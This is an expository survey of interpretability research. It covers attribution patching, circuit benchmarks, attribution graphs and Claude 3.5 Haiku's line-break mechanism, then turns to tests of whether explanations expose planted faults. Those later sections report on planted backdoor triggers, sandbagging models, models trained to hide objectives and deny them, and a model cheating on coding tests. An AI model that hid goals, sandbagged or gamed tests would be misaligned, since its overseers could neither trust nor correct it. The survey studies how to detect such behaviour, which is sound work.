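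To find out which of the positions a head attended to mattered, the analyst has to change one position at a time instead of removing the whole head. In the opening example, setting the most-attended token's value to zero but keeping its weight changes the output from 0.52 to 0.45, which confirms that the head copied little from it. Setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others instead raises the output to 1.5, because the second token's weight grows from 0.25 to 0.83. The first token therefore contributed little itself but greatly reduced the effect of the second, which none of the corrected scores for a single head reveal. Because the two interventions give such different results, the analyst should report which one they used. They should also measure its effect on the model's final output, because later layers may not use a change in the head or may reverse it.

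### Attention maps in vision-language models

A natural way to check a vision-language model's answer to a question about an image is to map where in the image the model attended. *AnswerMap* (2026) evaluates these maps in two ways, mainly using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agreement test has the model point to an object and measures how highly the map ranks that location, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The deletion test greys out the eighth of the image that the map ranks highest and counts how many correct answers change.

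The paper's own method cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands and tests each band separately by prompting the model to say whether it contains the object. The score for the area where a horizontal and a vertical band cross is the product of their "yes" probabilities.

| Map | Agreement with pointing | Answers changed, text in images | Answers changed, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
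| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| GAE | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Greying out one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| AnswerMap | 0.82 to 0.85 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random region | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On general questions, deleting the most-attended region changed no more answers than deleting a random one. Attention did better on questions about text in images but still did far worse than GAE, despite GAE's flaws. Attention sinks are one likely reason for the poor results. Another is that the test used whole layers, while *AnswerMap* cites evidence that only a few heads locate objects. An analyst who uses separate images to select those heads might get a more useful map.

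The agreement test favours AnswerMap, because asking whether a band contains an object is very similar to asking the model to point to it. The deletion test is fairer. On that test, the simple method of greying out one cell at a time does almost as well as AnswerMap, but it needs about four times as many runs.

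## Tracing one prediction with all three techniques

To explain a prediction from input to output, an analyst needs to know which parts of the network mattered, what they represented and how information moved between them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Chris Olah and colleagues, was an early attempt to join such techniques. It combined pictures of what an image classifier's hidden neurons respond to with attribution estimates of how much those neurons contributed to each class. Recent work takes a similar approach to language models, where an analyst must also explain attention.

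### Estimating patching effects with gradients

Activation patching measures the effect of an internal part directly, but every part needs its own run. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so patching each of them on many prompts is impractical. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a gradient. If a part has activation $a$ in the current run and $a'$ in the run on the other prompt, the estimated change in the output $M$ is

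$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

*AtP* (2024) explains that one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every part at once. The calculation is essentially gradient times input, applied inside the network with the other prompt as the baseline.

Attribution patching therefore has the same problem with saturation. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to a position with value 0 and 1% to a position with value 1. Patching raises the second position's attention score by 9.2, which reverses the weights and raises the head's output by 0.98. The gradient with respect to that score is only $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 0.09. Tanyel and Ayvaz's rule of thumb is that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of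 1%.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched part's own activation function hardly predicts it. Their correction adds a second-order term,

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. This takes one more backward pass for each part. For $M = a^2$ and a change from 1 to 3, the gradient predicts a rise of 4, and the extra term adds the missing 4. The correction can overshoot when the change is large, so a slower version splits the change into several steps. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

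| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on the name task in two of these models but barely helps with facts. Errors of this size can hide an important part of the model. For example, attribution patching ranked one GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens 27th, although it ranked 7th by its true effect. GIM, which did well in the deletion tests described earlier, was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, though Zhang and Wang point out that it was designed for a different goal.

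Reliability also varies between models. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error, so measuring a few components exactly can correct much of it. But for one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.09) between attribution patching estimates and activation patching results. Attribution patching is best used to shortlist components to check with activation patching. The check should also include a few components with low estimates, because saturation can give important components low estimates.

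### Which methods find the responsible parts

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods of finding circuits. It keeps the circuit $C$ as it is, replaces all other activations with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the full model's logit difference $m$ survives:

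$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every part has been replaced. The benchmark computes $f$ for circuits of many sizes and averages its distance from 1. A circuit with $f = 1.25$ therefore loses points for exceeding the model, which usually happens because the circuit omits parts that work against the answer. Such circuits do better on a second score, meant for analysts who only want to find what supports a behaviour.

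The table gives the first score for methods that rate individual connections. Lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The version with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over five steps between the two prompts, did best overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods only approximate it. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, and the separate effects may not predict the effect of changing many connections together, for example when one head can take over from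 another.

The benchmark also tests whether methods can locate a specific variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction for the variable, did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual numbers in the activation vectors. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it is trained to succeed at the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores.

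Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging several methods and from dropping connections whose effect changes sign between samples. The second approach was inconsistent, scoring 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where ordinary attribution patching scored 0.09, but only 0.01 on the name task in Qwen. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) searches for parts while allowing for interactions between them, and on some measures its circuits do better than those from exact patching of one part at a time. This supports the idea that testing parts separately is part of the problem.

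### Building an attribution graph

A circuit made of heads and feed-forward blocks shows where a computation happens but not what the parts represent. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, use learned features as the parts instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of up to 30 million features that reproduces the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. Putting these features in place of the blocks gives a replacement model.
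2. They run the original model on the prompt and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values from this run. The adjusted replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
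4. They prune the graph, group similar features by hand and label the groups.
5. They change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing the attention patterns makes the third step exact. With fixed weights, a head only adds up vectors from other positions, so the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

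$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ from a "Dallas" feature, 0.3 from a "state" feature and 0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 1.5, and the analyst can say that "Dallas" supplied two thirds of it. This is gradient times input again, but between features and without the approximation, because the frozen model is linear between them.

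Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one, then add up the influence over all routes to the output, using the same kind of series as CAGE. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by 20%.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and a shortcut that skipped "Texas". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento".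 This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, since replacing the state wouldn't have this effect if the model relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for these prompts the graphs cover only a small part of the computation.

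The largest gap is that the graph shows what an attention head copied but not why the head attended to that position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information acted through the attention pattern. The intervention experiments can't fill this gap, because they also hold attention patterns fixed. QK attribution, described earlier, was a later attempt to explain those patterns.

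Other gaps come from the replacement model. Without error terms, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of a set of moderately difficult cases. Error terms make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because something switched off its "can't answer" features.

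A replacement model can produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original and replacement models and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. Their case studies also usually change whole groups of features and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Such tests can confirm the general direction of an arrow in the graph, but not its exact strength.

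### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

The most complete combination of these techniques so far concerns how a model predicts line breaks in documents with lines of limited width. The main example in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is a text wrapped at 50 characters, whose last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The line has 42 characters, and a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the atomic number to 50, the model wrote "tin", which fits. The model receives tokens with no indication of their length, so it has to learn how long each one is and add the lengths up.

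The attribution graph outlined the computation. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one activated features for the distance to the limit. These combined with features for the planned word "aluminum" to predict a line break.

**Counting the characters.** A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions, so the probe's accuracy does not mean that the model stores the count along one direction. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. Two of them were active at "called", one covering counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65.

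The curve doesn't show how the model computes the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that several heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate. Near the start of a line, each head attends only to the previous line break, and after a certain number of tokens it spreads its attention over recent ones. Suppose a head switches after 8 tokens. Since tokens average about four characters, its estimate is about 32 characters while it attends to the line break and larger afterward, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

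On an attention map, this would look like an ordinary attention sink at the line break, and an analyst might hide it as noise. A gradient map of the prompt could highlight the line break and the words after it, but it wouldn't show that the model was adding up the words' lengths.

**Comparing the count with the line width.** The model stores the width of each completed line at the line break that ends it. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, attend to that line break when the current line is almost as long. Their query and key weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. If both curves were simple circles, the attention score for count $i$ and width $k$ would be

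$$\text{score} = \cos\big(\omega\,(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the head's offset and $\omega$ sets how quickly the angle changes. With a width of 50 and an offset of 5, the score peaks at 45 characters. A count stored on a single straight axis couldn't produce this peak, because the score would be proportional to $i \times k$ and keep rising with $i$. The curve therefore matters here, whereas the number comparison in Qwen described earlier needed only straight directions.

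One head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters are left. The model sums the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which gives each distance its own place on a two-dimensional curve.

Explaining this step takes all three techniques. The attention pattern shows a head attending to a previous line break as the line fills up, but not what triggers this. The curves for character count and line width align only after multiplication by the head's query and key weights, so plotting them in the residual stream doesn't reveal that the model compares them. The attribution graph has edges from the previous line break to the prediction, but it leaves out the comparison because it holds attention patterns fixed. QK attribution gives a clue to the comparison by pairing a feature for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" with one for "this line has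 35 to 50".

**Deciding whether the word fits.** Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary calculated from average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. In the graph, a "break predictor" feature received its strongest inputs from "say aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit. It raised the logit for a line break and lowered the one for "aluminum". The graph shows this mechanism for only one word, and the geometry explains why it can work for words of many lengths. An attention map would add little, because the model combines the two quantities at a single position.

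**Testing the account.** To change the model's count, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Doing this only in the curve's six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, changed whether the model broke the line. Removing these dimensions at one layer greatly increased the model's error on line breaks but had little effect on other tokens, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Changing the estimate of the number of characters left also changed the prediction as expected.

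Another test has the advantage of changing only the text, so it needs no artificial activations. On ordinary data, some of the counting heads also attended to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. If the account is right, adding "@@" to the aluminum prompt should disturb the count, and it did make a line break less likely. The probability of a line break was originally 0.79, and most of the 180 character pairs inserted had only a moderate effect on it. The most disruptive pairs were mostly code symbols, and they tended to draw the heads' attention away.

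The researchers had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They didn't know that the model treats line width and character count separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the features, but these were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the team measured their activity on text wrapped at known widths. Automatic labels may not solve this problem, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, found that they often miss a feature's role in counting.

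### What remains unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles words made of several tokens, or how it allows for uncertainty in its count. They also studied only one model and one task. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar geometry in three open models. They found comparable curves when a model could work out a quantity from individual tokens, but higher-dimensional or incoherent representations when it had to combine information across positions or extract it from meaning.

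A deeper problem is that several accounts may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", two algorithms with different intermediate steps.

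In such networks, many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms, each matched to its own set of neurons, also passed the intervention test perfectly. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish between explanations that already pass perfectly.

Larger models show similar ambiguity, though it is harder to measure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only the frequency of the tokens. The circuits had different connections, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.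 The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

But different circuits aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that defensible choices of analysis led to circuits that differed in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one of the paper's studies, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

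How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone may only need an explanation to predict or control what a network does, and several explanations can work equally well for that. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs stricter criteria.

In the line-break study, the ten features and the curve describe the same activations in different ways, so they aren't rival explanations. Feature dictionaries of different sizes contained features for similar ranges of characters, so the way the features divide the curve doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. But nobody has searched for a different algorithm that would pass the same intervention tests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far too large for anyone to check every possible algorithm.

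## Judging explanations by what they help people find

A faithful explanation can still be useless. A complete list of how each of a language model's 459,000 neurons affected an answer would be accurate, but nobody could use it to find a fault in the model. Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved the limit on complete attributions described earlier, therefore advise analysts to define the end task first. In most of the studies below, the experimenters planted a fault, a rule or a hidden behaviour in a network, so they knew the right answer and could measure whether an explanation helped anyone find it.

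### Hidden triggers and spurious cues in images

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, fine-tuned an image classifier to respond to 12 hidden triggers. One trigger, a smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a photo, made it classify the photo as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. They applied 16 attribution methods to images that contained a pasted trigger and measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, a leave-one-out method that covers parts of the image, beat it consistently.

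The test was easier than real use, because someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't already have images that show it. But its scoring was strict, since a map that highlighted only the few pixels the network relied on would match the whole patch poorly.

Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that need no example of the trigger. These generate or search for images that push the network towards the wrong answer. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. On average, they chose correctly no more than half the time with any method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None of the methods worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

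In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues that a network could use as shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of one age group. They trained some networks that relied on the cue and others that didn't. They then scored how closely each attribution map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical.

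With integrated gradients on the X-rays, the faulty network scored 0.67 and the sound one 0.46. In a dog-breed task, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. A user who saw the tag highlighted in such a map could easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background, all the attribution methods performed poorly, even if the analyst knew what to look for.

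Detecting a cue that nobody suspects is harder, because the user may look only at images that don't contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this ability and concludes, more hopefully, that some methods may be effective. Both studies of planted faults used older convolutional networks. Covering one part of the image at a time also did well in the 2026 vision-language test described earlier.

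### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median answers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
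|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided about a model they should have rejected.

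Other studies measure whether people can predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they predict how changing the input would change the output. The results are mixed. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier work in which explanations helped people judge whether a stock-price classifier was right, but implausible explanations in an image task made people underestimate the system's accuracy. People's impressions of an explanation also don't reliably match its measured benefit. Adebayo and colleagues mention a large study of image tasks in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

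### Predicting the effect of silencing a gene

Scientists also use explanations to learn about the subject a model was trained on. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of individual cells, with genes in place of words. Some biologists have treated their attention weights as evidence of which genes regulate which. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (February 2026), Kendiukhov tested this against experiments that reduced the activity of one gene at a time in a human cell line.

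For 280 such experiments, Kendiukhov used Geneformer's attention between the silenced gene and each of the other genes to predict which genes would change. The AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.703 for the ordinary correlation between the genes' activity. The normal variation in a gene's activity was a far better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.881, even though it doesn't depend on which gene was silenced. Three simple statistics about each gene together reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. The study included almost 560,000 pairs of genes, enough to detect gains far too small to matter in practice.

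In a second cell type, the simple statistics reached 0.942, and attention improved this by only 0.0001. Attention clearly beat correlation (0.747 against 0.658), which might have looked like a success without the comparison to simple statistics. The attention patterns in late layers do contain some biology, since they partly match known regulatory links, but this match doesn't help predict the outcome of an experiment once the simple statistics are available.

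Kendiukhov also removed the heads that best matched known regulation and found no significant loss, while removing 20 random heads caused a small one. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The baseline of 0.704 is for attention in layer 13. If the later scores also came from that layer, removing heads in layers 14 and above couldn't have changed them. The perturbation tests also used only Geneformer. For scGPT, the study mainly examined how well attention recovers known links between genes.

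Other techniques have had similar trouble with these models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched 29% to 59% of the features it found in the two models to known biology, but their specificity to perturbations was only 6.2%. Relevance propagation did better on a narrower question. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied it to a system that combines scGPT with a predictor of perturbation effects. The relevance of the input that specifies the perturbation closely tracked the effect of removing that input. Relevance scores for individual genes, however, recovered direct regulatory links only modestly and rarely matched the direction of the response.

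### Recovering a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques that examine a language model's internals add anything to what the model reveals about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten named fields. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

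An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one technique, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
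| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true and slightly hurt when they were false. Relevance patching, which combines attribution patching with relevance propagation, helped in every case. With only three example decisions, its advantage over showing the decisions alone grew to about 10 points when the model had no explanation or a false one. It was much better at identifying the fields that mattered than its overall accuracy suggests. An agent can identify the right fields and still get the thresholds wrong. This is probably why every method fell to around 60% on the most complex rules.

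Zhong and colleagues then examined what each technique's scores depended on. Gradient scores varied mostly with whether a field was part of the rule. Logit-lens scores varied much more with the field itself, whether or not it was in the rule, and SAE scores distinguished relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance. The logit lens and SAEs had detected the fields the model was reading, even when it wasn't using them. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants, including some with attention weights, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

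The fields had names and the rules were simple, which suits attribution. The models were also small, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger ones.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour that others have trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective. In another 2025 game, one team had to find which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and the models' outputs alone were not enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that SAEs and probes looked promising in that game, but only after the researchers knew which of the ten models were sandbagging, which is a much easier test than identifying them without that knowledge.

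Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers now often use AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent from July 2025 that solved the hidden-objective game 13% of the time using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%, because single agents tended to fixate on early guesses.

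Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* tested whether an auditor could find the one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier tools had succeeded at this task by helping auditors trace the habits to the training data. An auditor given written descriptions of the model's activations found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts this at four to five times the baseline rate.

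*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison with questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

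With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied passages, which the target continued as plain text without the usual chat format. A similar tool that supplied the start of the target's answer reached 51.6%, and one that had the target write the user's messages reached 53.2%.

Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by about 4 points when the training against confession was stronger. Steering the model towards honesty was especially harmful. It reduced the overall success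 rate to 22.3% because it often made the model admit to faults it didn't have.

Internal tools helped with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, 8 using SAE features and 14 using activation oracles. The features led the agent to AI policy, and the agent then confirmed the bias by asking the model about it. But two of the tools that only generated varied prompts succeeded in 15 runs.

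This comparison between looking inside a model and questioning it also reflects differences in the prompts and how well the agents used the evidence. The tools that read activations used 50 fixed, general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour limited to certain topics, while the best questioning tools generated new prompts during the investigation. Agents also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features for the format of such tests, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

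Results also depend on which models are tested. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found that questioning a model worked much better when it readily put its bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly concludes that the way researchers train such models strongly affects how interpretable they are.

### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

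The clearest success in these exercises used the original model as a comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. An agent that could read the differences identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, significantly more often than agents that could only question the models. The method found little or no trace of broad training, such as turning a language model into a chatbot.

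Most of the successes in this section occurred under one of two conditions. In some, the user already had a specific cue or a short list of named inputs to test, as with concept scores, the fields in *Pando* and the perturbation input in the cell model. In others, narrow training had left traces in the activations that the prompt didn't explain, so an investigator could look for whatever seemed out of place.

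Ordinary behaviour often meets neither condition. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", apparently caused the error, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

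The researchers then tested whether tools for reading a model's internals could help another AI model predict the effects of such edits. On 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, the predictor did no better with activation oracles, SAEs or natural language autoencoders than it did from reading the conversation alone. AUROC changed by −0.012 to +0.004 across the settings they tried. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

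Karvonen and colleagues also question how much such tools help people think of new hypotheses. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from the work on natural language autoencoders, including the Russian reply to an English prompt, without giving the causes. The models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

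A model trained on the results of past investigations wrote explanations of itself that helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often made confident, specific claims that were wrong.

The study did not test gradient attribution, the technique that helped in *Pando*, and it excluded activation patching because an intervention could come too close to running the experiment itself. Running the experiment is also practical for these behaviours, since a full investigation with prompt edits costs about one or two dollars. Internal tools would be most valuable when no edit can settle the question, such as when a model may have behaved well because it processed the prompt as a possible test, but its output never mentions this. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those harder cases.
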